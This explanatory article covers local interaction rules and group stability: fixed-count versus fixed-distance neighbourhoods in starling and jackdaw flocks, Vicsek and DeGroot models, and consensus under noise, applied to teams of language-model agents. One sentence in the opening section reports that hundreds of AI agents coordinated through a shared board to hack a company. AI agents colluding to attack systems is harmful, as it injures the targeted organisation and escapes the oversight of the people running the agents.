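# Local interaction rules and collective stability in large populations of AI agents

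## Who attends to whom, and what it means for a group to be stable

Flocks of birds, swarms of robots and teams of computer programs can act together without a leader because each member adjusts to what it observes of some of the others. Biologists, physicists and economists have studied such groups for decades, and can now study large teams of language models too. An *agent* is anything that observes others and adjusts its own behaviour, whether a bird, a robot or a program run by a language model. A group's behaviour depends partly on how clever each agent is and partly on whom each one attends to.

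Suppose 1,000 agents are working on the same problem and one of them writes something false. If each agent reads the messages of six peers and six peers read each agent, the mistake reaches six readers in the first round, at most 36 new ones in the second and at most 216 in the third. It needs at least four rounds to reach everybody, and some agent has to repeat it at every step. If all 1,000 agents instead read and write on one shared board, the mistake can reach everybody in one round without being repeated. The board spreads corrections and useful discoveries just as quickly. Up to 700 OpenAI agents used a shared board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026).

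The *attention network* records which agents attend to which. A link from A to B means that A takes B's behaviour into account, whether or not B does the same for A. An agent's *degree* is its number of links. Because links have a direction, each agent has two degrees, the number of agents it attends to and the number that attend to it. The two have the same average across the network, because every link counts once towards each, but they can be distributed very differently. If 1,000 agents each pick six peers at random, most have between two and eleven agents attending to them. If they all prefer the same few popular peers, those few each have hundreds of agents attending to them and most of the rest have none.

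A *hub* is an agent with far more links than most. *Broadcast* means that all or most agents attend to one source or channel. The shared board is a broadcast channel but not an agent, so it has no view of its own. Anyone who posts on it has as large an audience as a hub for as long as the post stays up.

### Neighbourhoods in space and in software

Animals mostly attend to others nearby, and *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007) compares two definitions of "nearby". In a *fixed-distance* neighbourhood (metric, in the paper's terms), an agent attends to everyone within a set distance, however many that is. In a *fixed-count* neighbourhood (topological), it attends to a set number of its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. The two rules can be told apart only when the group's density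 changes. If a flock spreads out in three dimensions until the birds are twice as far apart, a sphere that held eight neighbours now holds one. A bird with a fixed-distance neighbourhood of that size would then attend to one neighbour, while a bird with a fixed count of eight would still attend to eight. The study concluded that starlings keep to a fixed count of six or seven.

A second, less often noted difference is that fixed-distance neighbourhoods are mutual, while fixed-count neighbourhoods often aren't. If A is within two metres of B, then B is within two metres of A. But if each bird attends to its six nearest neighbours, a straggler attends to six birds at the edge of the flock, each of which may have six closer companions. The straggler can therefore follow the flock without any bird following it.

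A program has no position, so its neighbourhood depends on how it gets its information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must supply everything it is to take into account, including other agents' messages, as text. This text, the *context*, has a limited length. Reading every message also takes much more computation as the group grows. If each of 1,000 agents read the latest message from every other agent, the group would do 999,000 readings a round, compared with 6,000 if each agent read from only six peers.

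Birds seem to face a similar constraint. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, pointed out that flocks never become "full" as more birds join, and that schools of herring can contain millions of fish. Each animal's work must therefore be largely independent of group size, which would be impossible if every animal tracked every other.

So attention has to be selective, and for software agents the harness does much of the selecting. Four arrangements are common, and two of them use search software that scores how similar a stored message is to the agent's current query.

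| What the agent reads | Nearest counterpart in a flock | If the others write ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts by the accounts it follows | A fixed list of companions, near or far | Ten times the reading, from the same sources |
| The *k* stored messages most similar to its query | Fixed count | Still *k* messages, each a closer match |
| Every stored message above a similarity cut-off | Fixed distance | About ten times as many messages, until the context is full |
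| One shared channel | None; this is broadcast | Ten times the reading, the same for everyone |

The analogy with flocks is only partial. Birds share one space, and a bird's neighbours mostly stay the same from moment to moment. Similarity between texts depends on the query, so an agent's neighbours can change entirely from one question to the next. But with a cut-off, an agent that asks an unusual question may retrieve nothing and work alone, rather like a bird out of range. With a top-*k* rule, it always gets *k* messages, even when none of them is relevant.

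### Two rules for adjusting to neighbours

The network determines what an agent observes, and the agent responds according to a separate rule. Most of the theory is based on two simple rules of this kind.

The older line of work starts with computer animation. Reynolds wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path, so he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in decreasing order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Each boid responded only to flockmates within a spherical zone around it, and their influence faded with distance, so this is a fixed-distance rule. An earlier version drew every boid towards the centre of the whole flock, which made widely scattered boids converge on one point simultaneously and did not look like a real flock. Reynolds concluded that flocking "depends upon a limited, localized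 view of the world". The local version also allowed the flock to split around an obstacle, which a flock drawn to a single centre cannot do.

In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, threw out everything except the matching of direction. Their particles all move at the same constant speed. At each step a particle takes the average heading of all particles within a radius $r$, itself included, and adds some noise:

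$$\theta(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ sets the noise level. To measure agreement, Vicsek and colleagues added up the velocities of all $N$ particles and divided the length of the sum by $Nv$, where $v$ is the speed all particles share. This ratio is close to 0 when headings are random, because the velocities cancel, and close to 1 when all particles move the same way.

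With a lot of noise the particles never align. When the noise falls below a critical level, they settle on a common direction that was not set in advance. At a density of 0.4 particles per unit of area (with $r = 1$), Vicsek and colleagues put that level at about 2.9 radians, where $2\pi$, or about 6.3, would make headings completely random. Particles scattered evenly at that density have little more than one other particle within their radius at any moment, so a large group can align with very few neighbors per particle, provided that those neighbors keep changing as the particles move. Raising the density at constant noise also produces order. When density and noise are both low, the particles form separate groups that each move together in their own direction.

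The other rule concerns opinions. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it in 1974, and Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when it leads a group to the truth. Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate or a probability, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers held by those it attends to:

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

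The matrix $W$ describes the attention network and the strength of each link. Its entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ places on agent $j$, and it is zero where there is no link. Each row sums to 1.

One of Golub and Jackson's examples has three agents. A attends to B and C equally, B attends only to A, and C attends only to B:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

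Suppose that they are estimating a quantity whose true value is 30, and that they start from 10, 20 and 60.

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 25 | 23.1 |
| Limit | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The plain average of their first guesses was exactly right, but they agree on 24 because the guesses did not count equally. An agent's *influence* on the final number is the sum of the influences of those who attend to it, each multiplied by the weight they give it. Solving that for the three agents gives 2/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/5 for C, and $\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 20 + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 60 = 24$. C's high guess would have balanced the other two, but only A attends to C, and it gives C a weight of only 1/2.

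If one link changes, so that C attends to A instead of B, the same start gives opinions of 40, 10 and 10 for A, B and C after one round, and 10, 40 and 40 after the next. A and the other two keep swapping opinions forever. One agent giving some weight to its own current view is enough to make the swapping die out.

Both rules take averages, and some things have no sensible average. Reynolds ran into this problem when steering boids between skyscrapers, where flying north and flying east may both be good choices but a compromise between them would hit a wall. Agents choosing between two programming languages have the same problem. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also provides direct evidence against treating language models as DeGroot averagers. It measured how such agents revise their beliefs and found that classical averaging predicts a single step reasonably well but is wrong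 about where the group ends up. DeGroot's rule is best used as a baseline, because it lets us calculate exactly what a network does when the agents add nothing of their own.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Flock researchers often use "stability" to mean that a group stays together. Ballerini and colleagues measured this cohesion by simulating a predator's attack on a flock and counting the separate pieces afterwards. The counterpart for software agents would be a network that does not split into cliques that stop reading one another.

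Agreeing is different from staying together. Vicsek's particles can all fly in the same direction with nothing to hold them together; they stay within reach of one another because the simulation takes place in a box whose opposite edges join up. A team can also keep talking without ever agreeing. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents running the small model Qwen3-8B had to agree on a whole number. They often failed even in benign conditions, and larger groups did worse.

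A group may also need to respond to real change, and too much agreement hinders this. In *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations*, Mateo, Kuan and Bouffanais (2015) had one agent swing back and forth while the rest averaged over their neighbours. More links always helped the group follow slow swings but hurt when the swings were fast, because an agent with $k$ neighbours gives only about $1/k$ weight to the one with new information. *Optimal Network Topology for Effective Collective Response* (2018) reports the same pattern in an experiment with ten robots, and notes that strong alignment tends to "ossify" a group facing fast change.

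Finally, a stable group can be one that *resists error or capture*, where one agent's mistake, or a few agents that never change their views, cannot sway the rest. Under DeGroot's rule, where links are mutual and agents weight their neighbours equally, an agent's influence is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. If 1,000 agents each attend to six peers and themselves, each has an influence of one in a thousand. If instead one hub attends to everyone, and the other 999 attend only to the hub and themselves, the hub's influence is 1,000/2,998, or about a third, and it stays near a third however many agents join. An error of 30 in the hub's first estimate then shifts the group's final estimate by about 10. Golub and Jackson proved more generally that, as a group grows, its shared estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

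These properties can conflict. If every agent attends only to one particular agent, the group agrees in one round on whatever that agent believed. If every agent attends equally to all agents, the group also agrees in one round, but on the average of the first guesses, which is close to the truth when the group is large and the errors are independent. In Golub and Jackson's analysis, the speed of agreement has no general relation to its accuracy.

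Language-model teams sometimes agree quickly on something false. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted logs of agents' exchanges by what went wrong. In 1,913 of the 2,677 logs where the group reached its decision in a flawed way, the agents had settled too early or followed the majority without checking the answer.

The effect of the network on this is less clear. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. With the weighting of own against others' views that usually worked best, GPT-4o agents took 5.1 rounds on average to agree when each attended to two neighbours, and 3.4 when each attended to all six others. Han and colleagues warn that denser networks bring more "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which the group is unanimous, confident and mistaken.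 Yet average accuracy was higher in the denser network, at 85% compared with 79%. Average accuracy can rise while failures get worse, because when a mistaken group is divided, an observer can at least see that something is in doubt. The models are old by now, and a formula combined their votes by stated confidence, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would treat each other's messages if left to themselves.

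Responding to change conflicts with resisting error. A flock that turns when one bird spots a falcon will also turn when one bird mistakes a shadow for a falcon, because the neighbours see only the turn. If each bird waits until several neighbours have turned, the flock avoids many false alarms but responds more slowly to a real falcon.

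## Fixed-count and fixed-distance neighbourhoods in bird flocks

A falcon's attack changes a flock's density as well as its direction. Starlings under attack bunch together, spread out and sometimes split, yet hardly any bird ends up alone and the flock soon re-forms. Ballerini and colleagues concluded that a neighbourhood with a fixed number of birds could hold a group together through these changes. Their case rests partly on geometry, which applies to any group in space, and partly on photographs and simulations, which are less conclusive.

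### What spreading out does to a neighbourhood

In three dimensions, the number of birds within a radius $r$ is proportional to $(r/r_1)^3$, where $r_1$ is the average distance from a bird to its nearest neighbour. For a radius that holds seven neighbours at first, that gives:

| Spacing | Neighbours within the old radius | Birds with nobody in range | Radius that reaches seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
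| Halved | 56 | Almost none | Half the old one |
| Unchanged | 7 | 0.1% | The old one |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 | 13% | 1.5 times |
| Doubled | 0.9 | 42% | Twice |
| Tripled | 0.3 | 77% | Three times |

The values in the third column are for randomly positioned birds, where a sphere that holds $m$ birds on average is empty with probability $e^{-m}$. A perfectly regular flock would do worse if its spacing doubled, because every bird would lose all its neighbours at the same moment.

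A bird that loses contact with the flock also tends to stay separated. If its only rule is to align with birds in range, it flies straight on when there are none. Unless the flock is heading the same way, the gap widens and the bird becomes less likely to meet other birds.

A fixed radius also causes a problem when the flock bunches up. At half the spacing, a bird averages over 56 neighbours instead of 7, so a neighbour that has seen the falcon contributes about 1/56 of the average instead of 1/7.

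### Reading the rule off photographs

Between December 2005 and February 2006, Ballerini and colleagues photographed starlings over their roost at Rome's Termini station from the terrace of a nearby museum. Two cameras 25 metres apart took simultaneous pictures, ten pairs a second for up to eight seconds, and the difference between the two views gave each bird's position in three dimensions. The main difficulty was matching each bird between the two pictures, because all starlings look alike at 100 metres. A third camera, 2.5 metres from one of the first two, had nearly the same view as that camera. Software matched about 90% of the birds between those two similar pictures, then used the geometry of all three cameras to find the same birds in the remaining picture. The team located 88% of the birds on average, and in tests on artificial flocks fewer than 5% of the matches were wrong.

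They recorded about 500 flocking events, but most were too far away, too dark or partly out of view. From the 50 or so that remained, they picked ten, with flocks of 448 to 2,631 birds. Earlier three-dimensional studies of animal groups had been limited to a few tens of individuals.

Photographs show birds' positions but not which neighbours they attend to, so Ballerini and colleagues looked for evidence of attention in the positions. A starling's nearest neighbour tends to be off to the side and is seldom straight ahead or behind, possibly because starlings' eyes face sideways and they cannot see directly behind them. The tenth-nearest neighbour is equally likely to be in any direction. If two birds ignored each other, their relative position would not be expected to depend on which way they were flying, so the point at which the pattern disappears should mark the limit of the interaction.

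To find that point, they took the unit vector $\mathbf{u}_i^{(n)}$ from each bird $i$ to its $n$-th nearest neighbour and combined these vectors over all $N$ birds:

$$\mathbf{M}^{(n)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{u}_i^{(n)} \left(\mathbf{u}_i^{(n)}\right)^{\!\top}$$

The eigenvector of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalue, $\mathbf{W}^{(n)}$, points in the direction where $n$-th neighbours are scarcest. Their measure of the pattern, or anisotropy, compares that direction with the flock's direction of flight $\mathbf{V}$ (also a unit vector here):

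$$\gamma(n) = \left(\mathbf{W}^{(n)} \cdot \mathbf{V}\right)^2$$

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction in which neighbours are scarcest and the direction of flight. It equals 1 if neighbours are scarcest exactly along the line of flight. If the two directions are unrelated, it averages 1/3, because the squared cosines of the angles between any direction and three perpendicular axes add up to 1.

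$\gamma$ was well above 1/3 for close neighbours and fell gradually as $n$ grew. Ballerini and colleagues fitted a straight line to the falling part and took the value of $n$ where the line crossed 1/3 as the range of interaction, $n_c$. In a flock of 781 birds, $n_c$ was 6, and the sixth neighbour was on average 1.25 metres away.

The two rules are indistinguishable in a single flock with steady spacing, but the ten flocks differed in spacing, from 0.68 metres between nearest neighbours in the densest to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. A bird following a fixed-radius rule would respond to about eleven times as many neighbours in the densest flock as in the sparsest. If it responded to a fixed number of neighbours instead, its range would grow with the spacing, from about 1.3 metres to about 2.8.

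The count showed no trend with spacing. Differences in spacing accounted for 0.02% of the variation in $n_c^{-1/3}$, which would have changed linearly with spacing if the radius were fixed. They accounted for 78% of the variation in the range in metres, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The range is the spacing multiplied by $n_c^{1/3}$, so it has to grow with the spacing if the count has no trend. The conclusion therefore rests on the first figure. Ten flocks is a small sample, but the elevenfold change in the count that a fixed radius would have produced would have been hard to miss. The count averaged between six and seven, though the lack of a trend doesn't explain why.

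*Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) used a model in which each bird aligns with its $n_c$ nearest neighbours, and chose the $n_c$ that made the flight directions observed in real starling flocks most probable. The best-fitting count again showed no significant trend with density or with the number of birds, but its average was 21.2, about three times the earlier figure of seven. The two methods need not give the same number, because the earlier one measures how far a pattern in positions extends, while this one finds which count best explains agreement in direction. Together, the results support a fixed count much more strongly than they support the specific value of seven.

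### Simulated attacks

Ballerini and colleagues tested whether aligning with a fixed number of neighbours would keep a flock together when a predator attacked. They simulated 200 birds in two dimensions that averaged their headings as Vicsek's particles do, but without noise. The birds started close together, flying the same way, and met a predator that pushed each bird aside with a force that weakened with distance. In one version, each bird aligned with all birds within 0.15 units, and in the other, with its three nearest neighbours. The team then counted the groups that remained. Two birds belonged to the same group if a chain of birds connected them with no gap longer than 0.45 units, three times the alignment radius.

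| | Fixed distance | Fixed count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated attacks | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Most common number of pieces | 5 | 1 |
| Stragglers, as a share of all pieces | 43% | 5% |
| The same, with an obstacle instead of a predator | 24% | 0.7% |

In a flock of that size, a fixed-distance bird away from the edge began with at least four neighbours within its radius of 0.15, compared with three for a fixed-count bird. The fixed-distance birds' problems began when the attack opened gaps wider than the radius. The contrast between the two rules remained when Ballerini and colleagues gave nearer birds more weight, either by distance or by rank, so the rule for which birds counted as near mattered more than how quickly their influence faded.

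Cohesion is easier in two dimensions than in three because birds have fewer directions in which to separate. Cavagna, Parisi and colleagues (2012), in *Spatially balanced topological interaction grants optimal cohesion in flocking models*, compared the two rules in three dimensions and again found fixed-count flocks more stable. Kumar and De (2021), in *Flocking*, compared how well the rules produce a common direction of flight in open space, with no walls to keep the group together. The group stayed disordered below a minimum radius under the fixed-distance rule, and below a minimum number of neighbours under the fixed-count rule. Above those thresholds both rules could work, but the fixed count was more effective.

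In Ballerini and colleagues' simulation, birds align with their neighbours but are not drawn towards them. When each bird follows a fixed number of neighbours, a bird that the predator has knocked away still takes its heading from the flock. It ends up flying parallel to the others and the gap stops growing, but it does not return. Real flocks re-form, so starlings must do more than align.

### When all the neighbours are on one side

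A fixed count guarantees that every bird has neighbours, but not that the whole flock stays connected. Suppose six birds are on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12, and each attends to its two nearest neighbours. Each bird then attends only to the other two in its own group of three, so either group can turn away without the other reacting.

The same thing can happen with any count $k$. If $k+1$ birds are all closer to one another than to any other bird, they attend only to one another. With seven neighbours, eight birds can form such a closed group. The birds at the edge of the gap could hold the two sides together, but all their nearest neighbours are on their own side. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) calls this weakness "geometric instability".

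Choosing neighbours by direction as well as distance fixes this. If each bird on the line attends to the nearest bird on each side, the bird at 2 attends to those at 1 and 10, and the bird at 10 attends to those at 2 and 11. This connects the group without giving any bird more links than before.

In two or three dimensions there are at least two ways to do this. One is to require a minimum angle between any two chosen neighbours, so that once a bird has picked a neighbour on its left, it skips others in nearly the same direction. The other uses *Voronoi cells*. A bird's cell is the part of space that is closer to it than to any other bird, and its Voronoi neighbours are the birds whose cells touch its own. The cells on either side of an empty gap extend until they meet, so some birds have neighbours on the far side, however wide the gap. The number of Voronoi neighbours varies from bird to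 bird, averaging just under six on a plane and about 15 for points scattered at random in three dimensions.

Cavagna and colleagues found that flocks were significantly more stable when each bird interacted with spatially balanced neighbours, spread evenly in angle around it, than when it interacted with its nearest neighbours. The smallest number of balanced neighbours that kept a flock fully together was compatible with the number observed in starlings.

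In simulation, alignment alone has kept a flock connected but has not stopped it from spreading out. Ginelli and Chaté (2010), in *Relevance of Metric-Free Interactions in Flocking Phenomena*, modelled 16,384 particles in an unbounded plane, with Voronoi neighbours, some noise and no attraction. After ten million steps the particles were still heading in a common direction, and no subgroup had become independent, since a Voronoi network cannot split into disconnected parts. But the average distance between neighbours kept growing, as the square root of time. Ginelli and Chaté concluded that a realistic model of a flock in open space also needs attraction.

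Ginelli and Chaté found a second difference when they put the particles in a closed space. With a fixed radius, particles in crowded regions have more neighbours and align better than those in sparse ones. *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) describes this as a positive feedback between density and alignment, which can sort the group into dense bands that travel together, with disordered particles in between. With Voronoi neighbours, local order did not depend on local density, and they saw no bands even with about a million particles.

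Attraction and a connected network may still not be enough to keep a group together. *Vision and Body as Drivers of Topological Interactions in Collective Motion* (Zvezdin, Welch and Schaerf, 2025) compares several ways of choosing neighbours in a well-known model where animals avoid, align with or approach others depending on distance. Groups often split when animals responded to their $N$ nearest neighbours or their Voronoi neighbours. The paper also introduces a version in which the animals are solid ovals that react only to others they can see without obstruction. This version reproduced the swarming, circling and parallel motion of the original model, even though the ovals sometimes had fewer neighbours on average than the animals in groups that split. The simulations were two-dimensional, and the results changed with body shape and eye position. The findings suggest that the advantage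 of a fixed count depends on the rest of the model, including how an animal responds to a distant neighbour.

The problem of one-sided neighbours does not depend on flight, so it should also affect software agents that retrieve the $k$ stored messages most similar to their query. If two camps use different vocabularies, an agent in one camp may retrieve $k$ messages from its own side every time. The equivalent of spatial balance would be to pick messages that are relevant to the query but unlike one another, so that messages from each camp could still reach the other. Whether the agents would take notice of them depends on how language models respond to their neighbours, which we cannot learn from bird simulations.

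### What the photographs leave open

Ballerini and colleagues inferred the rule from the birds' positions at a given instant, not from watching one bird react to another. They acknowledged that this method would miss any interaction that didn't affect the flock's structure, but argued that such an interaction is probably less important than one that does. That is reasonable for ordinary flight but less so for emergencies. If starlings responded to distant birds only when one of them turned sharply, the response would matter a great deal during an attack but would hardly show in eight seconds of calm flight.

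Ginelli and Chaté raised a different objection. Density was fairly even within each flock, so the data would look the same if every bird used a radius scaled to its flock's average spacing. A count of six or seven corresponds to a radius of nearly 1.9 times the spacing. Ballerini and colleagues had already noted that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They preferred the count because it is simpler and fits experiments in which pigeons could tell small numbers of objects apart. To use a scaled radius, each bird would need some sense of the whole flock's average spacing.

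The two rules would select different neighbours in a flock with dense and sparse regions. Under a fixed count, birds in the sparse region interact over longer distances than the rest, while a radius scaled to the flock's average spacing is the same for every bird. The difference matters because an attack may thin out one part of a flock and leave the rest dense. A bird in the thinned part would keep its neighbours under a fixed count but could lose them under the scaled radius. Evidence from evenly spaced flocks cannot show which of these happens.

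Starlings could also follow a mixed rule, such as attending to their seven nearest neighbours but ignoring any bird more than five metres away. This rule would have produced the same data, because even in the sparsest of the ten flocks the nearest six or seven neighbours extended only to about 2.8 metres. A starling following it would still lose touch with the flock if it fell far enough behind.

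*Intermediate Interaction Strategies for Collective Behavior* (2025) tested another mixture in three-dimensional simulations. Each particle aligned both with those inside a radius and with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and one parameter set the balance between them. A nearly equal balance produced the most order and was much less sensitive to changes in density. The result comes from a model with no bird data, but it weakens Ballerini and colleagues' argument that evolution would have favoured a fixed count because nothing else keeps a flock together so robustly. The simulations also showed that a low overall alignment score can be misleading, because the particles sometimes formed several separate sub-flocks, each well aligned internally.

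### Jackdaws use both rules

The clearest evidence against a single rule for all flocks comes from jackdaws, a small species of crow. For *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019) filmed sixteen wild flocks in Cornwall. Six flocks, of 25 to 330 birds, were on their way to the evening roost. The other ten, of 4 to 120 birds, were *mobbing*, meaning they had gathered to inspect and drive off a predator. The researchers prompted the mobbing by placing a model predator on the ground and playing recordings of the calls jackdaws use to summon help.

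Ling and colleagues separated the effects of rank and distance by comparing neighbours of the same rank, such as third-nearest, at different distances, and neighbours of different ranks at the same distance. In mobbing flocks, birds flew in less similar directions the further apart they were, and rank made almost no difference. In flocks heading for the roost, neighbours were well aligned whatever their rank or distance. This is little evidence about the rule, because all the birds were going to the same place.

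The team therefore used the anisotropy of neighbours' positions, as Ballerini and colleagues had. This anisotropy depended mainly on rank in the roost-bound flocks, with a range of seven or eight neighbours, and mainly on distance in the mobbing flocks, with a range of about five metres. The roost-bound result is less secure. When Ling and colleagues compared the three largest of these flocks, which differed in density, the anisotropy curves nearly coincided for the first few neighbours but not from about the fifth onwards. They attributed the difference to the flocks' small size, which puts many of the birds near an edge.

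The two kinds of flock also differed in collective order, as the geometry predicts. Mobbing jackdaws were disorganised when sparse and moved together when dense. Across 154 groups, their order on Vicsek's scale of 0 to 1 rose with density $\rho$ roughly as $\rho^{0.37}$. Three groups shown in detail had densities of 0.002, 0.008 and 0.014 birds per cubic metre. A sphere with a radius of five metres holds about one bird at the lowest density and about seven at the highest, and the formula implies that order roughly doubles over that range. Roost-bound jackdaws were almost perfectly aligned at every density, although their shared destination must have helped.

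To test whether the predator itself could have produced this pattern, Ling and colleagues ran their mobbing simulation with each bird responding to its eight nearest neighbours instead of to those within a fixed radius. The flocks were then highly ordered at any density, with or without a predator, so the change in order came from the distance rule.

Ballerini and colleagues believed that a flock could stay together under predation only if each bird followed a fixed number of neighbours, and they expected other species to do the same. Jackdaws seem to drop this rule just when a predator is present. A starling chased by a falcon is safer inside the flock, but mobbing jackdaws are attacking the predator, so their flock can be loose. Ling and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a distance rule leaves each bird freer to watch the predator instead of keeping track of distant companions.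 They also mention an earlier study that reported chimney swifts using a distance rule when circling over the chimneys where they roost.

A fixed count therefore seems to be a way of flying together that suits some tasks and not others, rather than a general fact about birds. Ling and colleagues point out that robot swarms could switch rules in the same way. A program's harness could also do this, for instance by giving an agent a guaranteed number of messages while the group has to stay coordinated, and only closely matching messages while the agent works on its own task.

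### Sharp borders

A fixed count also affects the shape of a flock. Murmurations, the dense evening displays of starlings and some other birds, have sharp borders, and the birds on the outside stay there longer than expected. In an analysis described by Rothamsted Research (2025), the physicist Andy Reynolds (not the Reynolds who created boids) found that both features appear on their own in random models of movement when birds use a fixed count, but not when they use a fixed distance. GPS tracks of jackdaw flocks fitted the fixed-count version. Biologists had thought that both features might have evolved for a purpose, such as letting some birds spot predators sooner. The birds may still benefit from a sharp border, but they need not be doing anything to maintain it.

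A bird that stays longer on the outside of a flock spends more time with all its neighbours on one side, which is the position in which groups break up. It may also be more exposed to attack.

The finding also affects how to interpret the original photographs, because Ballerini and colleagues chose ten flocks out of about 50 for their sharp borders and strong cohesion. If following a fixed number of neighbours produces sharp borders, this choice favoured flocks that were doing so at the time. Starlings following a distance rule, as mobbing jackdaws do, would probably have formed looser, more ragged flocks, which the team would not have chosen.

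## How many neighbours to attend to in flocks and robot swarms

A bird that follows a single neighbour copies all of that neighbour's mistakes. If it averages over seven neighbours, their mistakes partly cancel out, but it has to track more birds and gives less weight to the one that has seen a falcon. Following more neighbours makes a group steadier, but sometimes slows its response to information that only a few members have.

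Maintaining links is also a burden for robots, because they compete for communication channels and run on limited energy. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025), a review of physical robot groups, recommends that robots limit what they send, when they send it and to whom. How much they can cut back depends on the swarm's task.

### Measuring disagreement under noise

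Young, Scardovi and colleagues (2013), in *Starling flock networks manage uncertainty in consensus at low cost*, used a model in which each agent keeps moving towards its neighbours while random disturbances push it off course:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i) + \xi_i$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s heading or opinion, $a_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$, and $\xi_i$ is the noise. An agent with $m$ neighbours gives each of them a weight of $1/m$. The model is DeGroot's averaging in continuous time, with noise added.

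For the whole group, the equation becomes $d\mathbf{x}/dt = -L\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$. The matrix $L$ is the *graph Laplacian*. Each diagonal entry is the total weight that an agent gives to its neighbours, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of one link. For four agents in a ring, each attending to the two beside it:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

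The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Each is the rate at which a particular pattern of opinions fades when there is no noise. If all four agents hold the same value, there is nothing to correct, so the rate is 0. If their values are 1, 0, −1 and 0, the first agent's neighbours average 0 and pull it towards 0 at rate 1. If the values alternate between 1 and −1, every agent's neighbours both hold the opposite value, and the pattern fades at rate 2.

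The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the *algebraic connectivity*. It is the rate at which the most persistent pattern of disagreement fades, so it sets the speed of consensus. When links are mutual, it is zero if the network is disconnected. It is a standard measure for groups whose members average with their neighbours, though it has failed to predict how populations of language-model agents behave.

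Noise keeps creating new disagreement while the links remove it. The *steady-state disagreement* is how far the group typically is from perfect agreement once the two balance. When links are mutual and equally weighted, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ settles at a variance of $1/(2\lambda_i)$ under noise of unit strength. The variance per agent, measured around the group's average, is then:

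$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{1}{2\lambda_i}$$

An agent with no links would drift without limit, with a variance of 1 after one unit of time and 100 after a hundred. For 100 agents that do have links, the formulas give:

| Each agent attends to | Algebraic connectivity | Time for the slowest disagreement to shrink by about two-thirds | Variance per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nearest 2 on a ring | 0.002 | 500 | 8.33 |
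| The nearest 4 on a ring | 0.005 | 200 | 3.51 |
| The nearest 6 on a ring | 0.009 | 110 | 2.05 |
| 6 others at random | About 0.3 | 3 or 4 | About 0.6 |
| All 99 others | 1.01 | 1 | 0.49 |

The ring does badly because it is slow to correct disagreements that stretch over long distances. If opinions rise gradually along one half of the ring and fall along the other, most agents have one neighbour slightly above them and one slightly below. The two pulls almost cancel, so most agents barely move. With two neighbours each, the variance is close to $N/12$, or about 83 for a ring of 1,000 agents. With every agent linked to every other, it stays near 0.5 at any size.

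Six random partners therefore achieve most of the reduction in variance that 99 would, while the six nearest on a ring leave more than three times as much variance as six random ones. Random links also helped in a different task. In the simulations in *Swarm-Inspired Generation of Collective Behaviors in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2026), agents that were each linked to about 30% of the group had to settle into target patterns of timing. Performance improved steadily as random links replaced local ones, and in groups of 100 and 120 it nearly matched that of a fully linked group. Agents in those groups still had about 30 links each, so the result is stronger evidence for mixing in random links than for using only six.

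Noise also makes the group's average drift, so its members can agree closely and still have a large error. The variance of the average is $t/N$ after time $t$, and no arrangement of mutual, equally weighted links can prevent this.

### Why seven might suit starlings

Young and colleagues applied this measure to 394 snapshots of twelve starling flocks of 440 to 2,600 birds. Ten of these were the flocks from which Ballerini and colleagues had inferred that each bird attends to six or seven neighbours. For each snapshot, they drew the network that would form if every bird attended to its $m$ nearest neighbours, for every $m$ from 1 to 11. They defined a flock's robustness as $1/\sqrt{V}$ and divided it by $m$, on the assumption that each neighbour takes up the same amount of a bird's attention.

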